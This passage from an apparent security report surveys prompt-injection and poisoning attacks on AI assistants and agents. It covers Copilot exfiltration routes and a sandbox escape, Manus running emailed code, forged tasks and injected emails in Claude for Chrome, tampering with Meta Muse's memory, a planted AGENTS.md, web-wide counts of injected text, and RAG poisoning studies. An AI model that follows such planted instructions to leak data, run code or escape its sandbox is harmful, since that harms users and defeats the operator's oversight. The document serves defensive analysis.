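On 3 December 2026, the same team, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). The researchers used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts (Infosecurity Magazine, *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*). The attack again began with an email, and Microsoft's detector failed to stop it. Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one presented as "a routine business requirement" (Cato report, quoted in TechRadar,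 *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*).

Each of the three attacks sent data out by a different route. In one, Bing fetched an image from an address that contained the data. In another, Copilot wrote such an address into a new document, and a Microsoft background process that handles saved files visited it. This could happen after the chat had ended, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. The third used Copilot's code interpreter, a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) that was supposed to have no outgoing network access. The researchers bypassed the restriction and sent data directly to an outside server.

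Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers. The EchoLeak fix had evidently blocked one exfiltration route without solving the underlying injection problem. It is less clear whether Copilot had become harder to attack since 2025, because that depends on how many prompts the agents tried without success.

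Two other teams attacked Copilot in different ways in 2026. Varonis, another security company, put the hostile text in the search parameter of a link, so that clicking the link submitted the text as the employee's own search. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) reports the theft of emails, meeting details and one-time login codes. In an attack by the data security company Rubrik, the employee uploaded a document with hidden instructions. The instructions made Copilot escape its code sandbox and open a two-way channel, through which the attacker could question the victim's Copilot while the victim saw only a harmless answer about the document. The sandbox had no internet connection, but the machine running it did, according to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*. Rubrik reported the flaw to Microsoft in February, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in April and paid a $48,000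 reward.

### Manus: a warning after the code had run

Manus is a general-purpose agent that users can connect to their Gmail accounts. In 2026, Salt Labs sent an email with hidden instructions to a connected account. In the first test, Manus recognised the instructions as malicious and told the user. Salt Labs, quoted in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, concluded that Manus had already started to follow the instructions when a safety mechanism interrupted it because the action looked dangerous.

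The researchers then wrote the content in an unusual encoding. Manus apparently tried to decode it for display, and in doing so ran it as a program on its server. The warning to the user came afterwards.

The program was a basic test statement. It showed that a stranger could use an email to make the agent run code, which is serious, but Salt Labs did not take anyone's data. A real attacker might also have tried to reach the accounts the user had connected. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works.

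A detector that runs alongside the agent can correctly flag an attack too late to stop it. Pydantic's library, described earlier, holds back tool calls until the input check has finished. A similar hold would have helped here if the detector would have reached the same verdict without the code having run. An older attack on Manus did not depend on timing. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes how injected text made the agent expose its machine to the internet with a tool that required no confirmation from the user.

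### Browser assistants in July and August 2026

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) covers attacks on AI agents that four research teams published within about ten days in July 2026, including one on a browser assistant and one that used poisoned memory. Manifold Security studied the browser assistant, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension, which has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. The extension did not check whether a click was real, so any other extension in the same browser could forge one and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity, and critical for users who had turned on a mode in which Claude acts without asking.

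This attack may contain no hostile text. Anthropic wrote the task, and only the user's click is fake, so a detector that reads the prompt would find nothing.

A second attack on the extension, in August, did use injected text. The user asks for a summary of recent emails, and one of them contains instructions that make Claude load and run the attacker's code in the browser. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* reports that the code sent the inbox to the researchers' server, and Claude then produced the requested summary. The researchers also aimed to have the code share every file in the user's Google Drive with their own account, which would keep its access even if the user changed their password.

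Zenity also attacked ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. According to SecurityWeek, Zenity needed only one comment planted in a discussion on X to take over a harmless request and control the agent on sites where the user was logged in. A browser's same-origin policy normally stops one site from reading another's data. An agent that works across several sites has to cross that boundary, so text it reads on one site can affect what it does on another.

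### Muse: changing what an assistant remembers

In November 2026, the research company NebuSec showed that an attacker could change the saved notes of Muse, Meta's personal assistant. Muse runs on a separate virtual machine for each user, and a service called Sentinel monitors outgoing traffic.

When Muse exported a malicious web page as a document, the page exploited the browser software that does the conversion and let the researchers run code on the machine. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, they then used a weakness in Sentinel to send out the conversation history and stored memories. They could also alter both, including what the user had asked Muse to remember. With further exploits, they gained full control of the user's virtual machine and reached login credentials that Muse could not access. They did not show that they could reach other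 users from there. Meta fixed the flaws before publication, and there is no evidence that anyone else used them.

Muse is an imperfect example of prompt injection, because the decisive step was an ordinary software exploit rather than a model following instructions. But tampered memory has the same effect however the attacker changed it. Suppose the accounts assistant had a saved note with Halden Paper's bank details, and an attacker changed the number. Every later request would contain a false fact from a source the assistant trusts, and there would be no planted letter to find.

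### A planted file for coding agents

Many coding agents, which read and write programs on a developer's machine, look for a file called AGENTS.md, where developers leave standing instructions about a project. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security said it had found a malicious AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like engineering notes but contained instructions for the agent to install malware and send out session tokens, which let anyone who has them use an account without a password.

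The researchers could not establish how the file got there, but they suspect a compromised website made the browser download it, which some sites can do without asking the user. They repeated the attack successfully with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. The attack used the agent's ability to install software and read credentials on the developer's machine.

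Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. It also says vendors have nothing to patch, since the agents are designed to follow such files. That is true of the current design, but vendors could change it, for example by having the agent ask the developer before using an instruction file from a folder that websites can write to. Forever Security advises developers not to start agents in the Downloads folder and to leave approval prompts and sandboxes on.

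### Few known victims, and no count of attempts

The planted coding file is the only one of these attacks that someone is known to have found on a customer's machine. The lack of other known cases is only partly reassuring, because few victims would notice such a theft and report it. The victim of EchoLeak would have seen an ordinary answer with no mention of the email, and the victim of the Claude in Chrome attack would have received the requested summary. The provider is more likely to notice because it has the server logs, but outsiders then have to rely on what the provider discloses.

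Case reports also leave out the attacks that failed. Suppose one detector stops 999 of every 1,000 hostile emails and another stops 100. A patient researcher will eventually find an email that gets past each one, and the two reports will look much alike. Counts of hostile text on public web pages give some idea of how often people attempt these attacks, but only the companies that run the checks know how many attempts they block.

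The choice of cases is also skewed, because researchers pick well-known products and publish what worked, and several of them work for companies that sell defences. Ravia's account of EchoLeak ends by recommending Aim's own real-time guardrail but gives no figures for its performance. These biases don't cast doubt on the mechanisms, since the vendors fixed most of the flaws and Microsoft paid for at least one of the reports. But a list of successful attacks on Copilot can't show that Copilot is less safe than a product nobody has examined.

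### Why ordinary controls let the attacks through

The network security products that companies already had before they adopted AI assistants did not help, because each is designed to detect unusual activity in its own kind of traffic and these attacks consisted mostly of normal activity.

| Control | What it inspects | Why the attack looked normal |
|---|---|---|
| Mail filtering | Sender, wording, links and attachments | The EchoLeak email was business text without malware. The SearchLeak link led to a genuine Microsoft domain. |
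| Malware scanning | Files that contain or behave like harmful code | The planted coding file held plain notes. The harmful package would arrive later, when the agent fetched it. |
| Web application firewall | Requests to the company's own web applications | Email and shared files do not arrive as such requests. The SearchLeak request went to Microsoft's site. |
| Data-loss prevention | Outgoing messages, uploads and files, for patterns such as card numbers | EchoLeak put the data in an image address. In other cases, the data left from the provider's servers. |
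| Access control | Whether an account may read a file or use a function | Copilot read only what the employee was entitled to read. Atlas acted where the user was already logged in. |
| Network allowlist | The destination of a request | EchoLeak's first request went to an approved Microsoft service, which contacted the attacker's server itself. |

ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, warns in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) that phishing protection and URL filters may have difficulty catching a SearchLeak link because it is on Microsoft's own domain. A company that relies on Microsoft's software could not use a filter that blocked that domain.

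The last row of the table matters most for enforcement. A network check can recognize stolen data by its destination if the data goes directly to the attacker, but the check fails if any permitted service will store the data or pass it on. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes a simpler case. Superhuman's email assistant allowed images from docs.google.com, a domain that also hosts Google Forms. An injected email made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails to the attacker's form. Superhuman issued a fix.

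An allowlist of domains is therefore only as strict as the most permissive service on it. The list that Ravia found for Copilot had dozens of entries, many with wildcards that cover every subdomain. Somebody would have had to check what each service does with an address supplied by a stranger. A list of exact addresses, or one that forbids any data in the request, would be much stricter but would break more features.

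Data-loss prevention might have caught some of these attacks if it had inspected the right traffic. In EchoLeak, the employee's browser sent the first request, and a company that decrypts its employees' web traffic could have seen that the request's URL, on a Microsoft domain, contained an outside address and some company data. A product would have flagged this only if the data matched one of its patterns, which a card number probably would but a sentence about a planned merger probably wouldn't.

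### Where an inline check could have stood

EchoLeak passed a detector and two output controls, so just adding another of each would be an odd recommendation. Its most recognisable feature was that the prompt combined text from outside the company with internal documents, and the answer contained an outside address. Ravia calls the first part a "scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes the model use data beyond that text, and regards it as the clearest sign of the attack.

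A check on the retrieved passages could note which ones came from outside, and a check on the response could then remove every outside address and image. Nobody would have to decide whether the email is hostile, but Copilot could no longer give an employee the link from a supplier's genuine email. Reddy and Gujral propose access rules based on provenance, and they report that Microsoft has started to strip certain links and images from incoming outside content. They also mention reported options to keep outside communications out of Copilot's input in some contexts. That would stop the attack much earlier, but Copilot would then ignore part of the mailbox.

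The output check would also have to find every address that the browser would treat as one. The attack exploited a difference between what Microsoft's filter treated as a link and what the software that displayed the answer did. Blocking outside images in the display software would be safer, since that software has to identify them anyway.

ReLeak shows that data can leave Copilot through the text of its answers, the documents it creates, and its code interpreter. A check on the answers does not inspect the documents, and neither an answer check nor a document check controls what the code interpreter sends. A company that asks for "output filtering" and gets it only for the chat window has left the other two routes unprotected.

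For Manus, the obvious place for a check is the tool call that runs code. The check could hold the call until the detector has finished, or refuse to run anything that came from an email. The second rule requires the application to track where text came from even after the model has decoded or rewritten it, which is much harder than labelling the email when it arrives. An easier alternative is to run the code in a sandbox with no credentials and no network, though Rubrik's escape from Copilot's sandbox shows that this boundary can fail too.

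Stopping the forged click in Claude for Chrome requires checking who started the task, which the extension can do by verifying that the click came from a person. Muse monitored the right traffic, but the monitor had a flaw, and attackers with full control of the virtual machine could also get around its restrictions. A monitor outside the machine would have avoided the second problem. Inspecting the model's tool calls probably would not have protected the altered memories, because the researchers changed the data with their own code. A history of changes stored elsewhere would at least let the user restore the earlier version.

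The coding agent is the most favourable case for a customer because it runs on the developer's machine. A proxy or library there can stop the agent before it installs a package, then ask the developer or check a list of approved packages. This rule applies however innocent the instruction file looks. But asking the developer only helps if they notice an unfamiliar package name among many routine requests.

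### Attacks that never cross the customer's network

Much of this advice is useful only to the company that runs the assistant. In September 2025, the security company Radware published ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which writes reports using material from the web and connected accounts. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research mode let attackers steal Gmail data* describes an email with an ordinary subject line and instructions invisible to the reader. When the user next started a research task on the mailbox, the agent took personal data from another email, encoded it, and sent it to an outside address.

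*Shadow Leak shows how ChatGPT agents can exfiltrate Gmail data* (2025) notes that the agent ran on OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. It fetched the email from Google's servers and sent the data out from OpenAI's. A gateway, proxy or firewall at the user's company would therefore carry only the request for a report and the finished report, neither of which need contain anything suspicious.

EchoLeak was slightly different because the employee's browser made the first request for the image. In ReLeak, the Bing route also began in the browser, but the document route and the code interpreter sent data from Microsoft's systems. For those two, an enforcement point on the customer's network would have had no outgoing request to inspect.

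A customer that routes incoming mail through its own filter can still remove hidden text before a message reaches the mailbox. This would have helped against ShadowLeak but not against EchoLeak, whose email read like one colleague writing to another. The customer can also choose which accounts to connect, and Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a useful test for that choice. Deep Research with a connected mailbox meets all three of its conditions: it can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these breaks the attack chain.

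Beyond that, the customer depends on the provider. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented EchoLeak, and Microsoft fixed it without any action from customers. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* states that a later Copilot flaw also requires no customer action. Such fixes protect all customers at once, including companies that are slow to install updates.

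OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own machines. Its tool calls and outgoing mail start there, so the owner can place a check on them. In *Prompt Injection via vCards and Email Enables RCE and Data Exfiltration*, Bansal reports that the security company Imperva attacked OpenClaw through shared contacts and location pins, which the program passed to the model without marking them as untrusted. A new version fixed this, but only for owners who installed it. Varonis separately used a single email to make an OpenClaw agent forward mock passwords and customer data to an outside address.

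Adversa, a security company, found that Grok, xAI's assistant, could leak users' data after reading a web page with disguised instructions. The attack still worked in August 2026, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), although xAI had known about it since June. Users of a hosted service have to wait for the provider to fix it, so during those two months customers could dependably protect themselves only by keeping private data out of Grok or not using it to read web pages.

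## Measurements of injected instructions on the public web

Outside researchers can search public web pages for injected instructions, but they can't count hostile emails in other people's mailboxes. Several teams searched the web in 2025 and 2026 and found thousands of pages with text meant to redirect AI systems. Most of this text was crude, and much of it came from site owners who wanted to keep AI crawlers away.

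### Searching 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave them 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one site). Running a detector on so many pages would have cost too much, so they searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They built this list from phrases in research papers and industry reports, then expanded it with synonyms. They also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and found another 3,346 page copies containing such phrases.

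The search produced 31,206 matches. Two reviewers decided whether each one worked as an instruction to an AI system or only quoted or explained one, labelling similar matches in groups and reading the unresolved ones individually. This left 15,387 confirmed instances on 11,722 pages. The reviewers didn't check matches in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page and browsers don't display. Khodayari and colleagues counted all of these as real because a standard header is unlikely to contain such a phrase. That assumption seems reasonable, but about half of the confirmed instances are in headers, so the total depends heavily on it.

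In the Common Crawl data, 12,075 of 27,860 matches (43%) were real injections. Much of the rest was material about prompt injection, such as tutorials, documentation, code examples and news articles.

The real injections were on 9,676 Common Crawl pages, about one in 124,000. An assistant that read 1,000 random pages a day would encounter one roughly every four months. But assistants don't read pages at random. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, although some kinds of site, including job listings and shopping, had higher rates even among popular ones. An assistant that screens job adverts probably encounters more injections than one that looks up flight times.

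The wording was very repetitive. When Khodayari and colleagues grouped instances that shared most of their words, 54 templates covered 95% of them. The most common template, with 3,504 instances, is an instruction to return random numbers. Another appears on 1,018 hosts, half of all affected hosts, so there may be far fewer people involved than hosts.

Of the affected Common Crawl pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection in that copy. The search started from pages that still had an injection, so this figure doesn't show that most injections last a year. A list of known pages would stay useful for some time, but an attacker could easily set up a new site that isn't on it.

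### What the instructions ask for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instances by purpose. One instance can have several purposes, so the numbers add up to more than 15,387.

| Purpose | Instances | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Output random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't reuse this page or train on it |
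| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a given phrase in a job application |
| Replace the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 | Write about something else |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Give only positive reviews, or cite this page as the authority |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys |

Site operators placed about 80% of the instances. Comments and other visitor contributions accounted for only 1.4%, though Common Crawl contains little social media, where such contributions are most common.

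Google reported a similar mixture in April 2026 from a scan of Common Crawl. Its threat researchers first searched for well-known phrases. Gemini, Google's language model, then judged whether the suspicious text fit the page's subject, and people reviewed the results. The researchers found pranks, instructions to add useful context to summaries, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away. One page lured agents to a second page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections tried to steal data or delete the reader's files, but Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. It found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

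Two security companies focus more on the malicious cases. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described twelve examples in March 2026, including a page with instructions for an agent to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. It also found an advertisement for "military glasses" with 24 hidden attempts to make an automated ad reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this worked on a deployed ad reviewer.

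In Unit 42's data, 28.6% of injections only tried to produce irrelevant output, and 14.2% tried to destroy data. Unit 42 grades severity by what the injection's author intended, so a one-line comment telling a model to delete its database counts as critical even if no model would do it. Unit 42 published percentages without totals, so readers cannot compare its figures directly with Khodayari and colleagues' counts.

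*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani) presents examples that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites. One gave a complete PayPal transaction with steps for an agent that can make payments, and another directed agents to a donation link, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that another security company, Zscaler, had found hidden text that pushes agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

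Forcepoint's researchers took the reuse of templates across several domains as a sign of organised tooling. They may be right, but reuse is weak evidence, because Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse among harmless notices and pranks, which people copy from each other. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether these injections work. They randomly selected 100 differently worded injections, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials, and the researchers read all the answers.

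| What the model received | Followed the injection | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the HTML stripped out | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The three smallest models did worst, following 8.0% of the injections in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. Khodayari and colleagues think HTML structure helps because it shows the model that a sentence was in a hidden element or a comment. Once a program strips out the HTML, the same sentence looks like part of the article.

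The low rates for HTML and raw responses overstate the model's resistance to injection, because these inputs were often too long for the model, and a model that fails to produce a summary also fails to follow the injection. The snapshot is a fairer comparison because it caused few errors. However, plain text normally omits headers and comments, and a snapshot may leave out some hidden elements, so the model may never have received the injection in some trials. The rate for injections that did reach the model could therefore be higher for both plain text and snapshots.

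Models warned about the injection in 25.1% of trials, and the two closed-source models did so most often. But in six cases a model recognised the instruction and still obeyed it, for example by switching to German. An application that treats the model's warning as proof of safety would have missed these cases.

When a model followed an injection in this test, it usually wrote something silly in a summary. None of the models could send an email or pay anyone, and the site owners had not tuned their text to any particular model. The results are therefore little evidence of what a determined attacker could do to an assistant with tools.

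### Growth and criminal interest

Google repeated its scan on several editions of Common Crawl and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the underlying counts. If the first scan found 50 malicious pages, the increase would be 16 pages. An increase is plausible because agents that can make payments are more attractive targets, but three months of growth from an unknown base is a weak basis for a forecast.

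Criminals are at least discussing the method. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes closed forums where people develop and advertise tools for indirect injection, including injections in calendar invitations and malicious advertising. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that some sellers offer subscriptions. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) repeats Proofpoint's findings, so it is not independent confirmation.

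Another security company, Bitsight, followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP together rose 67%, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). AI-related discussion as a whole grew 45% over the same period. Injection might account for very little of the 67% rise, because that figure combines three topics.

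An advertisement also doesn't prove that the product works. Bitsight could not verify the results that one seller claimed for an AI hacking tool, and sellers of injection tools have the same reason to exaggerate. The forum reports are reasonable evidence that some criminals expect to make money this way, but they don't include the number of attacks or victims.

### What a phrase filter would catch

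A filter that looked for the same phrases in front of an assistant would catch everything that Khodayari and colleagues counted, because they found it by looking for those phrases. On the Common Crawl pages, the share of all injections that such a filter catches is

$$\frac{12{,}075}{12{,}075 + M}$$

where $M$ is the number of injections in the same pages with wording that isn't on the list. If $M$ is zero, the filter catches all of them. If $M$ is 12,075, it catches half. Nobody knows $M$, and Google's scan doesn't help, since Gemini only judged pages that a phrase search had already picked out. Forcepoint's searches relied on typical phrases too.

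Reading a random sample of the unmatched pages would give an estimate of how many injections were missed, but the sample would have to be very large. If these were as common as the ones found, 100,000 pages would contain fewer than one on average.

$M$ is probably not zero. Unit 42 found pages whose wording was disguised to get past keyword filters, and Khodayari and colleagues expect their list to miss heavily disguised injections and those in other languages. The EchoLeak email, which never mentioned AI, shows that an attack doesn't need the usual phrases.

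Some risks involve no injection. Many sites now publish files called llms.txt to help AI agents read them. Researchers checked 6,214 domains of large companies and defence contractors and found 120 with such files pointing to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. They registered some of the names and supplied harmless packages that reported each installation. Within an hour they had a report from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. A criminal could have supplied malware instead. The files were ordinary documentation containing a mistake, so a phrase filter would have had no injected instructions to detect. A list of approved packages could have stopped the installs, as with the planted coding file.

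Only 43% of the matches were real, but false alarms were rare on the web as a whole. About 10,700 of the 1.2 billion pages, or one in 112,000, had matches but no confirmed injection. The rate would be far higher for an assistant that reads security news, or for a document store that includes the company's own training material on prompt injection. For example, Unit 42 opens its report by asking AI agents not to follow the examples in it, and a filter that looks for text addressed to AI agents might well flag this protective notice.

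A filter also needs a sensible response to a match. Many of the instructions are requests from site owners who don't want AI systems to use their work, and whether to respect them is more a policy question than a security one. Blocking the page would at least do what those owners asked. If a useful page has a prank in its code, it would be better to remove only that passage.

### Hidden text

Concealment may be a better signal than wording. About 70% of the confirmed instances were in parts of the page that browsers never display, such as headers, comments and metadata. Sites hid others with tricks such as matching the text to the background colour, which brings the share invisible to readers to at least 87%. The researchers could confirm only 236 as visible, though many others had disappeared before they checked.

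An application could therefore remove most of these injections without judging their wording, by giving the model only what a person would see. This filtering has to happen before the page becomes plain text, so it belongs in the code that fetches the page. Simple text extraction usually discards comments but keeps white text on a white background, and afterwards nothing distinguishes that text from the article. A gateway that receives only the assembled prompt couldn't identify which text had been hidden. Removing hidden text would also remove some harmless content, such as menus that open on a click.

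Visible injections would remain, and they may be more common than the small number suggests. In Unit 42's data, 37.8% of injections were visible, often in places where few people look, such as footers. The two results probably differ because the teams collected pages differently, and it's unclear which is closer to what assistants encounter in use.

### Where nobody has counted

Common Crawl leaves out anything behind a login, sites that block crawlers and most social media. Google reserved social media for a separate study. An archive can also miss a site that shows its injection only to AI agents. None of these scans covered email, shared drives or other private documents, where most of the attacks on Copilot began.

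These gaps matter because public pages and private messages suit different attackers. Someone who puts an injection on a public page has to hope that a useful agent reads it. Someone who emails a company's accounts department can choose the victim, write for the assistant that company uses, and leave nothing in a public archive. None of the counts here would include the letter with Halden Paper's false account number. Even if researchers could search the company's drive for all 3,963 phrases, they would still miss the version of the letter without instructions.

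## Experiments on poisoned document stores

Researchers have measured how often false documents, like the planted letter without instructions, change a model's answer. They build document stores, add false texts and ask the questions those texts target. An attacker who knows the question and can add a document to the store can usually get the model to give the answer the attacker chose. Checks on how the documents read have done little to prevent this.

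### Two conditions for a planted passage

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, divide the attacker's problem into two conditions. Let $q^*$ be the target question, $a^*$ the false answer the attacker wants, and $p$ the planted passage. The retrieval condition is that $p$ ranks among the $k$ passages that the retriever $\mathcal{R}$ returns from the store $\mathcal{D}$:

$$p \in \mathcal{R}(q^*;\ \mathcal{D}\cup\{p\})$$

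Arzanipour and colleagues' definition of a successful attack requires only this. The generation condition is that the model, after reading those passages, gives the attacker's answer:

$$\text{LLM}\big(q^*,\ \mathcal{R}(q^*;\ \mathcal{D}\cup\{p\})\big) = a^*$$

An attacker who can't see the store can't test the second condition, because the model's answer depends on which other passages the system retrieves. Zou and colleagues therefore tested each text by giving a model the question with only that text as context. They assumed that a text that works alone will probably also work alongside others.

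For the supplier payment, suppose the application fetches five passages and the closest genuine ones have these similarity scores:

| Passage | Score |
|---|---|
| Letter with the genuine account number | 0.81 |
| Invoice from March, with the same number | 0.78 |
| Supply contract | 0.74 |
| Email about a late delivery | 0.69 |
| Price list | 0.66 |

A planted letter that scores 0.76 ranks third and pushes the price list out of the top five. The model then receives two account numbers and has to choose one. A letter that scores 0.64 ranks sixth, so the model never receives it. Five planted letters that all scored above 0.81 would fill the top five, and the model would never receive the genuine number.

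### Five planted texts for each question

Zou and colleagues' main experiment resembles that last case. The attacker knew the exact question and could add five texts for it, but could not read the store or query the retriever or the model. Each text consisted of the target question followed by a short false account written by GPT-4. Opening with the question kept the text close to it in the index.

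The stores came from three standard collections of questions and source texts: Natural Questions (2.7 million texts) and HotpotQA (5.2 million), both based on Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO (8.8 million), based on web pages. With Google's PaLM 2 answering 100 short factual questions from each collection, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. Giving the attacker the retriever's parameters made little difference.

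Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output. This sometimes slightly overstated the success rate. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, for example, the rate was 97% by this method and 92% when people read the answers.

The two conditions were also tested separately. On Natural Questions, texts that only repeated the question were always retrieved but produced the false answer for only 3% of questions. Texts with only the false account were retrieved about half the time and produced the false answer for 69% of questions. Texts with both parts did so for 97%.

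The system retrieved the planted texts for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions, and none of the answers changed. A company that checks its assistant with a general set of test questions would therefore probably not notice them.

However, the attacker could plant five texts and the application retrieved five passages, which made the second condition easy to meet. On Natural Questions, 96% of the passages given to the model were planted. The model had almost no contrary evidence, so the experiment shows little about how a model handles conflicting documents.

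### One text that discredits the others

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object that an attacker will rarely get five texts into a store for every question. When they allowed only one text per question, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell to between 52% and 69%, depending on which of four GPT models answered.

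Their own attack, CorruptRAG, also uses one text. The text claims that documents giving the correct answer are out of date and that newer information supports the attacker's answer. The attacker therefore has to know both the question and the correct answer, but can usually get the answer by asking the system first. In a second version, a language model rewrites the claim as ordinary prose. Across the same three collections and four models, the two versions succeeded between 84% and 98% of the time.

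The attack succeeded about as often when Zhang and colleagues raised the number of fetched passages from 5 to 30, probably because the planted text gives the model a reason to discount every passage that disagrees. Adding more of those passages therefore doesn't help much. A false letter from Halden Paper would naturally do the same, because any company that changes banks tells its customers to disregard the old details.

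### Rephrased questions and split documents

In PoisonedRAG's main experiment, the poisoned texts were short enough to go into the index whole, and the user typed the question exactly as the attacker expected. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, tested four earlier attacks without these advantages. Their application split documents into chunks of 128 tokens and fetched the closest three. They used questions about Harry Potter, news articles and scanned documents.

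AuthChain, the best of the earlier attacks, adds references to made-up authorities. It succeeded 54% of the time on the Harry Potter questions with Llama-3-8B. When the user phrased the question differently, the earlier attacks' success rates fell by a further 40–50%. Splitting a poisoned document can weaken an attack similarly by separating the words that match the question from the false answer. The retriever may then fetch the harmless fragment and leave the one with the false answer in the store.

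Hu and colleagues show that an attacker can plan for ordinary document processing, so the failure of an older attack in a company's own tests doesn't show that such processing protects its system. They trained a small language model to write planted texts of about 30 words, rewarding it for texts that still worked after a random split or with a rephrased question. With one such text per question, Confundo succeeded 88% of the time in the same test, and its success rate fell by only 7% when the question was rephrased. Without that reward in training, success fell to about 60%.

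The attacker needs no access to the target system. Hu and colleagues trained against substitutes for the retriever and the answering model, and the resulting texts still worked on systems that used different ones. Success rates ranged from 86% to 92% across the answering models they tried, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker also doesn't need to train on every question. The success rate on news questions was 74% for those left out of training and 83% for those included.

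Hu and colleagues also suggest that a site owner could defend against unauthorised AI services by hiding false text in a page's code, so that the services give wrong answers about the site. In their demonstration on the homepage of a made-up academic, only 2 of 40 previously answerable questions still got correct answers. An application would avoid this problem if it removed hidden text before indexing, as recommended in the web measurement studies.

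### How much the test set-up matters

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026), the most recent of these attacks, plants one document that presents the correct answer as formerly accepted, describes invented events that overturned it, and attributes the new answer to several institutions. The attacker has to know the question, and a language model supplies the presumed correct answer.

| Study | Planted texts per question | Store | Retrievers | Answering models | Success rate | What the attacker must know |
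|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 | 2.7 to 8.8 million texts | Three | Eight, including PaLM 2 and GPT-4 | 88–99% | Exact question |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | Same three collections | Same three | Four GPT models | 84–98% | Question and correct answer |
| Hu and colleagues | 1 | Longer documents in 128-token chunks | Six, including keyword search | Several, including Llama-3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% on Harry Potter questions | Question, in any wording |
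| Lu and colleagues | 1 | 115 to 9,139 genuine passages | Four | Four with 4 to 8 billion parameters | 61–91% | Question |

The success rates in the table are not directly comparable, partly because of how the test stores were built. For ToxicRAG, Lu and colleagues indexed only the genuine passages linked to their test questions, which for Natural Questions meant between 115 and 127 passages. They then added 100 planted documents, so nearly half the store was false. On average, 47% of the fetched passages were planted, many of them presumably for other questions. The 86–91% success rate on Natural Questions is therefore little evidence of how well the attack would work on a store with millions of genuine documents.

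MS-MARCO gave a somewhat fairer test, with 9,139 genuine passages. A planted document was retrieved for 66% of the questions, and the attack succeeded for 61–63%. If the attack could succeed only when a planted document was retrieved, the models accepted the false answer in more than 90% of those cases, and most of the attack's failures happened at retrieval.

The comparison with other attacks is less convincing. ToxicRAG matched or beat the best alternative in all twelve combinations of collection and model, by 0 to 11 percentage points. But each figure comes from a single run, and Lu and colleagues can't guarantee that every attack faced the same questions. Two of their runs with nominally the same settings gave 88% and 71%. CorruptRAG scored between 28% and 77% in their tests, much worse than in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Differences of a few points between these attacks probably mean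 very little.

None of the four studies tested a leading model from 2026. A stronger model might be more likely to flag a conflict between two documents, which would at least warn the employee, but it still couldn't determine which account number is genuine from the numbers alone.

### An agent's searches and stored memory

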